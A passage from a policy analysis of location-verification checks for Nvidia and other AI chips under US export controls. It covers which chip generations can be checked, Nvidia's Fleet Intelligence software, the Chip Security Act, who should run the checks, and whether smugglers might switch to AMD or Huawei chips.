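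Beijing's opposition hardly matters for catching smugglers, because the checks don't need its cooperation. The commercial risk is that governments or cloud companies in other countries might come to share Beijing's suspicion and buy from Huawei instead. The CAIS Action Fund expects the checks to increase sales, because the US could sell more freely to countries where it could verify what happened to the chips. Some buyers in Malaysia and the other countries under the November 2026 licence requirement might well accept a location check if it got them a licence sooner.

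## What a rule covering only Nvidia chips would reach

Nvidia's share of smuggled computing power is an upper limit on what a location rule for Nvidia chips could cover. Even if the rule applied to nearly all smuggled chips, it could check far fewer. Some older Nvidia chips can't securely prove their identity to a distant server. Hundreds of thousands of newer ones are probably already in China, and their owners have no reason to cooperate.

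### Which generations can answer a timed check

A chip needs a hard-to-copy secret key to sign its reply to a timed check. Hopper was Nvidia's first chip generation to support confidential computing, which relies on such a key and protects data while a chip is working on it. Nvidia's location software also uses confidential computing, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

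The Decoder reported that Nvidia was expected to offer its location-checking software on Blackwell chips first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that working prototypes already exist on the H100, a Hopper chip, so Hopper chips should be able to follow. The prototypes show that the hardware is good enough, but it is unclear whether Nvidia's own software now checks a Hopper chip's location as securely as a Blackwell chip's.

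The older A100 lacks this feature. Ordinary software could still report an A100's serial number, but a smuggler who controlled the host computer could fake the report.

| Nvidia chips | Can they answer a timed check? | Most practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Timed messages |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes, in prototype | Timed messages, after a software or firmware update |
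| A100 | Not securely | On-site audit |
| Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 | Not securely | On-site audit, if the law covers them |
| Chips already smuggled into China | Only if the owner cooperates | Audit of the original buyer |

If roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes, they made up about 70% of that year's smuggled computing power. If future smuggling is similar, a check that worked only on Blackwell chips could cover about 70% of the smuggled computing power, and one that also worked on Hopper chips could cover nearly all of it. Leaving out the A100 would reduce coverage only slightly, because it is much slower than the newer chips.

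The mix should become easier to check as Nvidia's new sales shift to Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A growing second-hand trade in Hopper chips could slow this down, which is a good reason to update Hopper chips while their lawful owners still have them.

Whether a rule would cover gaming cards depends mainly on how the law is written. The RTX 4090 has a total processing performance of about 5,300, which is above the main threshold, and at least one Chinese university has tried to buy some. In August 2025, the proposed Chip Security Act would have covered some high-end consumer cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A June 2026 version excludes anything that the maker did not design or market for data centres. The exclusion matters little at present because the large smuggling cases involve data-centre chips.

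### Chips that Nvidia has already sold

A new rule works best on chips that haven't left the United States yet. Under the June 2026 version, a chip needs a security mechanism when somebody exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that a Malaysian company bought in 2024 and kept would apparently not need one. Selling the server to another company would bring it under the rule.

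The same version also allows the Commerce Department to verify the ownership and location of any covered product that "has been exported". This would cover older chips too, but through inspectors and paperwork. Such an audit can't bring back chips already in China, but it could still be useful, because a front company that cannot show inspectors the H100s it imported in 2024 may still be buying Blackwells.

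Timed checks will do almost nothing about the chips that smugglers have already delivered, because an owner in China can keep a machine offline and refuse every update. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate until a rule took effect at the end of 2027, the smuggled total would grow from 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate, to about 1.6 million.

A timed reply could confirm that a licensed Nvidia H200 is in China, but not whether it is in the licensed buyer's data centre or a military laboratory in the same city. For Nvidia chips that entered China lawfully, the requirement that Chinese recipients screen their customers matters more than location.

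### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia has already started a limited version of location verification for its own chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software began in December 2025 as an optional program, which a company spokesperson called a "customer-installed software agent" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

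The software is no longer voluntary for some cloud providers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia's stated aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion."

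Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all the covered GPUs were B200s, they would make up about 1% of the AI computing power that all makers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025.

The new requirement should raise that number, but it's hard to tell how quickly. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a trade report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says Nvidia has not given a start date, listed all the customers the requirement will apply to, or explained whether they must install the software on older equipment. It also says Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

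Neoclouds are a sensible place to start. In Grunewald and Aird's 2023 scenario, fake cloud providers moved about 90% of the smuggled chips and small shell companies moved the rest. Megaspeed was also a cloud provider. But the requirement would not cover a front company posing as a biotech firm or a trading house, and it might not cover one that buys its servers from a reseller without dealing with Nvidia.

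A dishonest neocloud could also install the software only on the machines it has kept. Nvidia would see 2,000 healthy chips in Kuala Lumpur, and would notice a problem only if it knew that the company had bought 10,000. The software's reports are therefore only as useful as the sales records Nvidia checks them against, and those records get worse each time a chip changes hands.

### The Chip Security Act

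A law would reach customers that Nvidia's own terms do not. The Chip Security Act would apply to controlled AI chips and the computers that contain them, whoever makes them. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines the covered products by their export-control categories, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers, and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". An AMD MI300X falls under the same categories as an Nvidia H100.

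The amendment doesn't require timed messages. It lists several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and Commerce could accept any of them:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for
- timed messages from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

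Only a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable could certify itself. American companies would also have to show that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company could probably use this option for its data centre in Malaysia, but a new Malaysian front company should find it difficult.

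"Periodic" audits need not be random, and a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, correctly identified this weakness in an earlier version of the Act. Commerce could fix it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

The bill also leaves out chips inside the United States. A smuggler could buy servers from an American reseller and ship them abroad under a false label, as prosecutors say happened in the Houston case. The chips would never have come under a location requirement. The known cases of this type are small compared with the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, in which the chips first went to buyers in Asia.

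If the president signed the June 2026 version into law at the end of December, Commerce would have the following deadlines:

| Time after enactment | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| One year | End of December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
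| Two years | End of December 2028 | Report on possible improvements |

Commerce could then take another two years to require the improvements, or decide not to require them. The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanisms, according to Rehman. These are maximum times, so the bill allows Commerce to move faster.

A smaller change, to the reporting requirement, may matter more than the dates. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. In the June version, the final rule "may include" that duty, and the checks would be much less useful for enforcement if nobody had to report failures.

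In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The bill's prospects have improved over the past few weeks. By 10 November, lawmakers and advocates thought new allegations about Huang had made the measures more likely to pass (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*).

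Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and Congress could release the defence bill within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the package. As of 5 December 2026 it isn't law, and the final wording may differ from the June version.

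### How an Nvidia-first phase could fit

The June version would let Commerce vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", depending on the risk of diversion. Commerce could therefore require timed messages for Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore while accepting audits for AMD chips there. It could also start with Nvidia in mid-2027 and leave the other makers until the one-year deadline.

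Without a waiver, Commerce could not permanently exempt the other makers, because the bill would require every covered product to have some mechanism within a year. To grant a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers are not enough to deal with foreign chips that aren't covered. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. Smugglers' preference for Nvidia chips wouldn't meet those conditions.

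So the Act could accommodate a rule that gives Nvidia chips the strictest check, or gives it to them first, but it is a poor fit for a rule that only ever covers Nvidia chips.

BIS may not need to wait for the Act. It already attaches conditions to export licences, such as the laboratory tests for H200 shipments to China. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for many sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It could make a timed check a condition of those licences, starting with Nvidia. This would be quicker than waiting for the Act, but it would not cover sales to buyers in India or Taiwan unless those sales also needed a licence.

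### Which part of the coverage matters most

A simple formula shows how much smuggled computing power the checks would expose:

share exposed = Nvidia's share × share of smuggled Nvidia chips that can be checked × chance that a failed or missing check leads to detection

The second term must describe the chips that smugglers buy, which may differ from Nvidia's exports as a whole. If 90% of exported chips were enrolled in a checking system but smugglers bought mostly from the other 10%, the second term could still be very low.

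Suppose that Nvidia chips provide 97% of smuggled computing power, that 60% of that portion is on chips that can be checked, and that a failed check leads to detection 70% of the time. The checks would then expose 0.97 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 41%, of all smuggled computing power. The 60% is close to what a Blackwell-only system would achieve if a few buyers never enrolled. The 70% is a guess, because nobody has run such a system against smugglers.

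| Scenario | Nvidia's share | Can be checked | Leads to detection | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 97% | 60% | 70% | 41% |
| Every other maker included, at the same rates | 100% (all makers) | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Nvidia's share is lower than it seems | 80% | 60% | 70% | 34% |
| Hopper chips and most buyers enrolled | 97% | 90% | 70% | 61% |
| Many buyers not enrolled | 97% | 30% | 70% | 20% |
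| Quick and thorough follow-up | 97% | 60% | 90% | 52% |
| Little follow-up | 97% | 60% | 30% | 17% |

Including every other maker adds just over one percentage point. Raising the share of Nvidia chips that can be checked from 60% to 62% would add about as much. If BIS had to choose, enrolling more Hopper chips would clearly be better, on these figures, than extending the system to AMD.

This supports starting with Nvidia, although it assumes that smugglers keep buying the same chips. An Nvidia-first rule could still prevent less evasion than its supporters expect. In the earlier hypothetical case, location checks stopped 80% of smuggled Nvidia chips and prevented about 46% of all evasion. With the starting values here, the checks would expose only 42% of smuggled Nvidia chips (0.6 × 0.7), and stopping just those chips would prevent about 24% of all evasion. The true figure could be higher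 if the checks deterred smugglers or cut off front companies early, and lower if investigators found the chips only after they had reached China.

### Who should run the checks

Whoever runs the checks has the most influence over the last term in the formula. Nvidia is the obvious candidate because it has the firmware, the chips' identity records and a working system, but a failed check may implicate one of its own customers. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that documents show $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, nearly three times the value of the chips Megaspeed is known to have imported by November 2025. An Nvidia employee who reported missing chips at Megaspeed would have put a very large account at risk.

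Nvidia's past statements are another reason for caution. In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of diversion to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. A bipartisan group of senators later argued that press reports contradicted such claims and asked the Commerce Department to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and its intermediaries, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

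In his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His earlier statement may have been sincere, but prosecutors now allege that large shipments were under way when he made it, which shows that a seller's assurance was poor evidence about smuggling.

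Some lawmakers go further and accuse Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks (AP, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). That would be serious if true, because BIS does not allow exporters to avoid finding out what a buyer intends. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). No court has found that Nvidia or Huang broke the export rules.

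Huang's brief resignation matters here only because of its connection with Megaspeed. According to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), he stepped down on 12 November 2026 amid reports about his personal life, including reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that President Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had found no sign that Huang had acted illegally, but also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

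The relationship illustrates why an outsider should see the results of the checks, though it doesn't prove that anyone at Nvidia gave Megaspeed special treatment. Even at a company with good procedures, staff may be unsure whether to report a customer with ties to the chief executive. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager authorized the release of chips that a smuggling group then tried to export.

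Nvidia has promised to strengthen its supervision. A new compliance chief will report to both Huang, the chief executive, and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Reporting to the board is useful because it lets the compliance chief raise problems without going through Huang. Nvidia also has strong reasons to catch smugglers, since it could face penalties or lose licences if it doesn't. But these reasons are weakest when others would probably never discover a missing shipment without Nvidia's own data.

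If Nvidia ran the checks and reported only half of the failures that should lead to detection, the share of smuggled computing power that the checks exposed would fall from 41% to 20%. This loss is more than 15 times the gain from extending the rule to every other chipmaker.

BIS could run the checks itself. It has no sales to protect and can investigate or penalize a company when a check fails. The June version of the Act would also let it record each chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from designers, distributors and sellers. The main obstacles are that BIS has few people in Southeast Asia and that some foreign customers would be uneasy about a US government server contacting their machines, even if the reply revealed little.

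Those customers might be more willing to accept an independent auditor, such as the BIS-certified third party that CSET prefers. But an auditor who depends on Nvidia or the buyer for next year's contract also has a conflict of interest. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on exporters.

An outside body could run the landmark servers without being able to impersonate a chip, because Nvidia can keep the secret keys inside the chips and publish certificates that let others check the signatures. The outside body would still depend on Nvidia for firmware and for a complete list of the chips Nvidia has sold. BIS could check that list against TSMC's production records and the server builders' shipping records.

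Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared tracking chips to tracking parcels: "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment." But Amazon or its contractors usually have the parcel until it reaches the customer, whereas Nvidia often doesn't know where a chip goes after the first sale. Later owners would have to report each resale to whoever keeps the register. Nvidia can require this in its own contracts, but only a government can require it of a reseller that has no contract with Nvidia.

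The cheapest safeguard for BIS would be to let Nvidia operate the system at first, but have it automatically report every failed or missing check to BIS and Nvidia at the same time. Nvidia could then explain innocent failures, such as broken chips and network faults, without deciding which failures the government hears about.

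## Whether smugglers would switch to other makers' chips

If buyers had to prove the location of their Nvidia chips but not their AMD chips, smugglers would have a reason to switch to AMD. How many would switch depends on why they buy Nvidia chips now. A smuggler who buys them because most AI chips on sale are Nvidia's would switch fairly readily. A smuggler whose customers insist on Nvidia would switch only if the difference in price or risk became large enough to change the customers' minds.

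### Nvidia's share of the chips within smugglers' reach

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65% of the total for the five makers compared by Voronoi, a data graphics site. Google accounted for 976,000, AMD for 226,000, Amazon for 221,000 and Huawei for 132,000. All 12 cases in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion appear to involve Nvidia chips. If smugglers had picked chips at random from this market, the chance of all 12 cases involving Nvidia would be 0.655¹², or about 0.6%.

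Smugglers could not buy from the whole market. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip ownership attributes Google's and Amazon's chips to those two companies and Huawei's to customers in China, which leaves AMD as the alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia shipped 93% of the combined computing power of Nvidia and AMD chips. With that share, the chance that all 12 known cases would involve Nvidia chips is about 42%, so the cases are quite compatible with smugglers having no preference between the two makers.

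Large companies also take most of the chips before they reach resellers. Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's accelerators to Meta and Microsoft, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing power. None of these companies is likely to sell servers to a trading firm that might smuggle them.

If these five companies took 80% of AMD's accelerators and 71% of all the computing power shipped that quarter, everyone else would have received about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and 45,000 of AMD's. Nvidia's share of those remaining chips would be 96%, or 92% if the five took only 60% of AMD's output. This calculation is rough because the 71% describes everything the companies own rather than what they bought in one quarter. Still, the large majority of smuggled chips would be Nvidia's even if buyers in China had no preference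 between makers.

### Why buyers in China prefer Nvidia

Buyers do seem to care who makes their chips, though. CNAS says Chinese AI laboratories want smuggled American chips because they perform better, are available in larger numbers, and have more mature software. CNAS was comparing them with chips the laboratories could buy legally, but Nvidia's software is also more mature than AMD's.

Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to run calculations on its chips. People training models seldom write CUDA code directly and instead use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls routines that Nvidia and others have tuned for Nvidia's hardware over many years. AMD has its own platform, ROCm, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) need a different compiler. Ordinary PyTorch code often runs on AMD chips with few changes. Custom routines need rewriting, and a program that runs correctly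 may still run slowly until somebody tunes it. A chip's usable performance can therefore be well below the figure on its data sheet.

Google makes its own AI chips but still rents out Nvidia's because many cloud customers work with Nvidia's software, according to heise online's *Nvidia competition*. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia chips will account for about 91% of the chip mentions it tracks in AI papers this year. AMD's accelerators have 472 mentions, about 1%, although AMD shipped 5% of the computing power in Voronoi's comparison. Air Street Press warns that papers are a poor guide to what private companies use, but they are probably a better guide than shipments to what is used by the universities and small firms that buy a few smuggled cards at a time.

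Chinese engineers have also had more legal experience with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's China-specific chips made up around 15% of its sales while it could export them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, and analysts put H20 shipments at about a million in 2024. AMD never built a comparable base. It designed a weaker AI chip for China, but Fortune (2024) reported that US officials had blocked it. If BIS approves sales of AMD's MI325X, which has qualified for case-by-case review since January 2026, more Chinese engineers could gain experience with ROCm, and smuggled AMD chips would then be worth more to them.

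Nvidia's hardware is also easy to trade. Several builders sell similar Nvidia servers, so a smuggler has a choice of suppliers. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs 123 kg, according to Grunewald and Aird, and a freight company can handle that without special arrangements. This server format gives Nvidia a large advantage over Google, whose TPUs come as part of bigger systems, but little advantage over AMD, whose accelerators go into similar servers from some of the same builders.

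A broker also has reason to stay with Nvidia because he can sell to another buyer if a deal falls through. Dozens of dealers in China trade H100 and B200 servers, and there is a going price. He might get a good price for an AMD server too, but he would have to look for a buyer while holding several hundred thousand dollars of illegally exported stock.

### What has changed since 2023

Grunewald and Aird modelled only Nvidia chips in 2023, but they expected most of their analysis to apply to other makers' chips. They named AMD and Cerebras, an American start-up, as possible future contenders. They left out TPUs because Google did not sell them at the time.

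By July 2026, however, Google had started shipping TPU systems to customers, and it expected most of the revenue from these agreements in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google rents out TPUs in its own cloud, sells systems for customers' data centres, and supplies TPUs to a cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, also reports agreements with Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI, and says Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers.

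A TPU can now sit in a building that Google doesn't control, but a front company would still have trouble getting one. Google's customers are fairly few and mostly large, and Google sells the chips as complete systems with compilers, storage and optical networking. A thief who removed some of the chips would have to rebuild much of the rest without Google's help. The risk of smuggling will rise if smaller cloud companies start buying TPU systems and reselling them second-hand, but there is no sign of such a trade yet.

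Amazon's Trainium chips are harder for smugglers to get. Epoch AI still treats Amazon as the owner of all of them, and customers rent them through Amazon's cloud. A Chinese company might rent them through an intermediary, but that would be remote access rather than smuggling.

AMD is therefore the only other American maker that already sells large numbers of suitable chips in a form smugglers know how to move.

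### AI laboratories and smugglers' customers

The most advanced AI laboratories no longer depend on Nvidia alone. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it would use. Of these, 10 gigawatts were for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD's MI450 and 10 for a custom chip designed with Broadcom. Air Street Press counts 5 of Anthropic's 6 gigawatts as non-Nvidia. It thinks this understates Anthropic's use of Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, because Anthropic has disclosed only part of those commitments in gigawatts.

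TPUs have gained more ground since then. Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy them and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Meta was also in talks to buy TPUs, and that Google hoped to take up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years. Much of this capacity is still on order, but these companies evidently believe they can make other chips work.

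Switching would probably be harder for a smuggler's customer than for a large laboratory. A laboratory that signs a contract for several gigawatts gets years of predictable supply and the attention of the maker's engineers. It can also spread the cost of adapting its software over many more chips. If fully adapting the software cost $20 million, that would be $20 per chip for a million chips, but $50,000 per chip for the 400 in the Florida case, about twice what Nvidia charged on average for an H100.

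A smuggler's customers buy whatever has come in, often a mixture of models, and can't be sure of getting the same chip next time. Nvidia told Axios that it gives diverted systems no service or support (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026), and AMD would presumably refuse as well. The lack of support matters less to buyers of Nvidia chips, because many engineers and repair shops in China already know Nvidia's products.

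The difference is smaller for a customer who only wants to run a popular open model. Developers have already adapted much of the widely used software for AMD chips, so a customer who uses it without custom routines may need days of work instead of months. AI systems that write code should also reduce the work in harder cases.

Large Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have excellent engineers who could certainly port a model to AMD chips, and both companies have a reason to get used to working without Nvidia. Companies like these already adapt their code to domestic chips, which is at least as difficult. The difficulty of porting alone would therefore not stop the richest buyers from using smuggled AMD chips.

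But those buyers also have reason to fear American sanctions. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for this reason, and an unlicensed AMD server would expose them to the same penalties. They could instead rent smuggled AMD chips from a smaller Chinese company that takes the legal risk, and a supplier with one large customer might well buy the chips that customer asked for. This seems the most plausible way for AMD smuggling to grow quickly.

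### The price at which buyers would switch

A buyer who cares only about cost would compare the two chips by what he pays for each unit of useful work:

cost of useful work = list price × smuggling markup ÷ usable performance

A chip's markup is its price in China divided by its ordinary price abroad. Suppose a rival chip ordinarily costs 0.7 times as much as an Nvidia chip, delivers 0.6 times the usable performance and has a markup of 1.5. Matching one Nvidia chip's performance with rival chips in China then costs 0.7 × 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 1.75 times the Nvidia chip's ordinary price, so the buyer should switch once Nvidia's markup passes 1.75.

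The threshold varies a great deal between buyers and with the supply of the rival chip.

| Situation | Rival's usable performance | Rival's markup | Nvidia markup at which the buyer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Large company with strong engineers | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Small buyer with custom CUDA code | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rival chip becomes scarce in China | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

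The last row matters because the markup mainly reflects scarcity, not the smuggler's costs. Among the prices Grunewald and Aird collected in 2023, the largest markup was 140%, for the A800, which was legal in China at the time. The banned H100 sold for only 25% above its normal price. If thousands of Chinese buyers turned to a small supply of AMD chips, the rival's markup would soon rise above 1.5.

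The resale markup on smuggled Nvidia chips used to be modest. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two examples from its table, a batch worth about $50 million sold for $103 million (about 2.1 times as much), and another worth $180 million sold for $230 million (about 1.3 times). These markups fall on either side of the illustrative threshold.

Prices for the eight-chip B300 server have since moved a long way past it.

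| Date | Reported price in China | Markup over the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The first two prices come from The Next Web (2026), which gives a US list price of around $550,000. The June figure is from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and the latest is from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The markup rose as the US cracked down on smuggling, and location checks would probably have a similar effect.

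A markup of 5 exceeds every threshold in the earlier table. At that markup, a smuggler could sell the illustrative rival at more than four times its list price and still undercut Nvidia. The cost of porting software would hardly matter either. To recover $20 million of software work, a buyer would need about 145 servers' worth of computing power if Nvidia's markup were 2, but only about a dozen if it were 5. If the formula included everything that affects smugglers' choices, they would be bringing large numbers of AMD servers into Shenzhen.

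### Why buyers have turned to older Nvidia chips

There is no public evidence that smugglers are switching to other makers' chips. A switch may have gone unnoticed, since most reporters ask dealers only about Nvidia. It may also be too early to see one, because the highest prices are recent and a new smuggling route takes time to organize.

The asking prices may be misleading too. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites Shenzhen resellers who say that B300 servers are out of stock, so some of the quoted prices may not correspond to any sale. The cost of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while American rents fell by about 7% over roughly the same period. That increase is still small compared with a fivefold markup.

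Buyers who can't get a B300 have turned to older Nvidia products. The resellers mention the H200, the H100 and even the A100. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had roughly tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that Chinese companies were modifying gaming cards to run AI models. This is the best available evidence of a real preference for Nvidia, because it shows what buyers chose when their first choice became scarce.

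The preference may be rational. If an A100 server has the usual eight chips, it provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the June price was about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. A B300 server at $1.1 million cost about $60,000 per H100-equivalent. The illustrative rival falls in between, at almost $44,000 per H100-equivalent of usable performance. This assumes an H100 costs $25,000, which puts the rival at $17,500 at list price and $26,250 after its markup. A buyer who could make do with old chips therefore got cheaper computing from A100s than from the rival, and didn't have to change his software.

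Old Nvidia chips can't replace new ones indefinitely. Many of the A100s in China entered lawfully before October 2022, and reselling them within the country doesn't add to its total. They also use more electricity for the same work and have less memory than newer models. If location checks kept new Nvidia chips out for several years, old ones would become more expensive and AMD's chips would become more attractive each year.

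### How much AMD could replace

Supply limits switching more than preference does. At the rate of late 2025, companies outside the five largest owners would receive about 180,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents of AMD chips a year, compared with about 4.5 million of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a tenth of that Nvidia supply.

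If smugglers diverted the same proportion of the available AMD chips, they would get between 19,000 and 38,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 4% to 8% of what they smuggled in 2025. The earlier hypothetical case assumed that location checks would stop 80% of smuggled Nvidia chips and that smugglers would replace a quarter of the loss. To replace that much with AMD chips alone, they would have to divert between about a quarter and a half of all the AMD accelerators that smaller buyers receive, which AMD and its distributors would find hard to miss.

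If smugglers replaced only 8% of the stopped computing power, the share of evasion prevented in that case would rise from 46% to 56%, as long as they found no other way around the checks. They do have other ways, including remote access, so this is a reason for optimism about only one part of the fourth premise.

The estimate would change if AMD sold many more chips through distributors, as it would in a boom in small Asian cloud companies using AMD hardware. A front company's orders would be less conspicuous among theirs. An Nvidia-only rule might encourage such a boom by making AMD chips less trouble than Nvidia's for honest buyers. OpenAI's 6-gigawatt order won't change the estimate, because those chips go to one well-known customer.

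### Huawei's chips as the likelier substitute

For most Chinese companies, a domestic chip is more attractive than a smuggled AMD one. They can buy it openly, pay no smuggling markup and call the manufacturer when it breaks. The software they port to it also stays useful for longer, because no future American rule is likely to cut off their supply entirely. Beijing has also been pushing companies toward domestic chips, and its customs service has held up even Nvidia chips that the US had approved for sale.

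Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have already begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Semafor describes a scramble for Huawei's chips after a new AI model suggested that they could perform very well. Researchers are also using Huawei's chips more, although from a low base. Air Street Press projects 213 mentions of the Ascend 910 in papers this year, up from 137 in 2025.

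Huawei can't easily meet all this demand. In late 2025 it was shipping about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year, so it would have had to roughly double its output to replace everything smuggled that year, despite the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a company that gives up on smuggled B200s and buys Ascends outbids another Chinese company for them. China's total computing power would then still fall by the full amount of the lost B200s, at least until Huawei can expand production.

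A switch to Huawei would therefore undermine location checks much less in the short run than a switch to AMD, since every smuggled AMD chip adds to the computing power in China. In the long run, a switch to Huawei might matter more, because customers who can no longer get Nvidia chips will help pay for Huawei's next factories and write the software that makes its chips easier to use. But any effective export control has this drawback, and extending location checks to AMD would not reduce it.

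BIS could watch for a switch to AMD cheaply by having someone ask the Shenzhen dealers who offer B300s to price an AMD server too. A vague promise would be weak evidence, but several firm quotes with delivery dates would be a good reason to bring AMD under the same checks without waiting for a court case.

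## Other ways smugglers would adapt

Smugglers could also keep buying Nvidia chips but change other things, such as the model, the timing, the route or what they tell inspectors. They have already done most of this under earlier controls, which gives some evidence of how quickly they adjust.

### How smugglers have adapted so far

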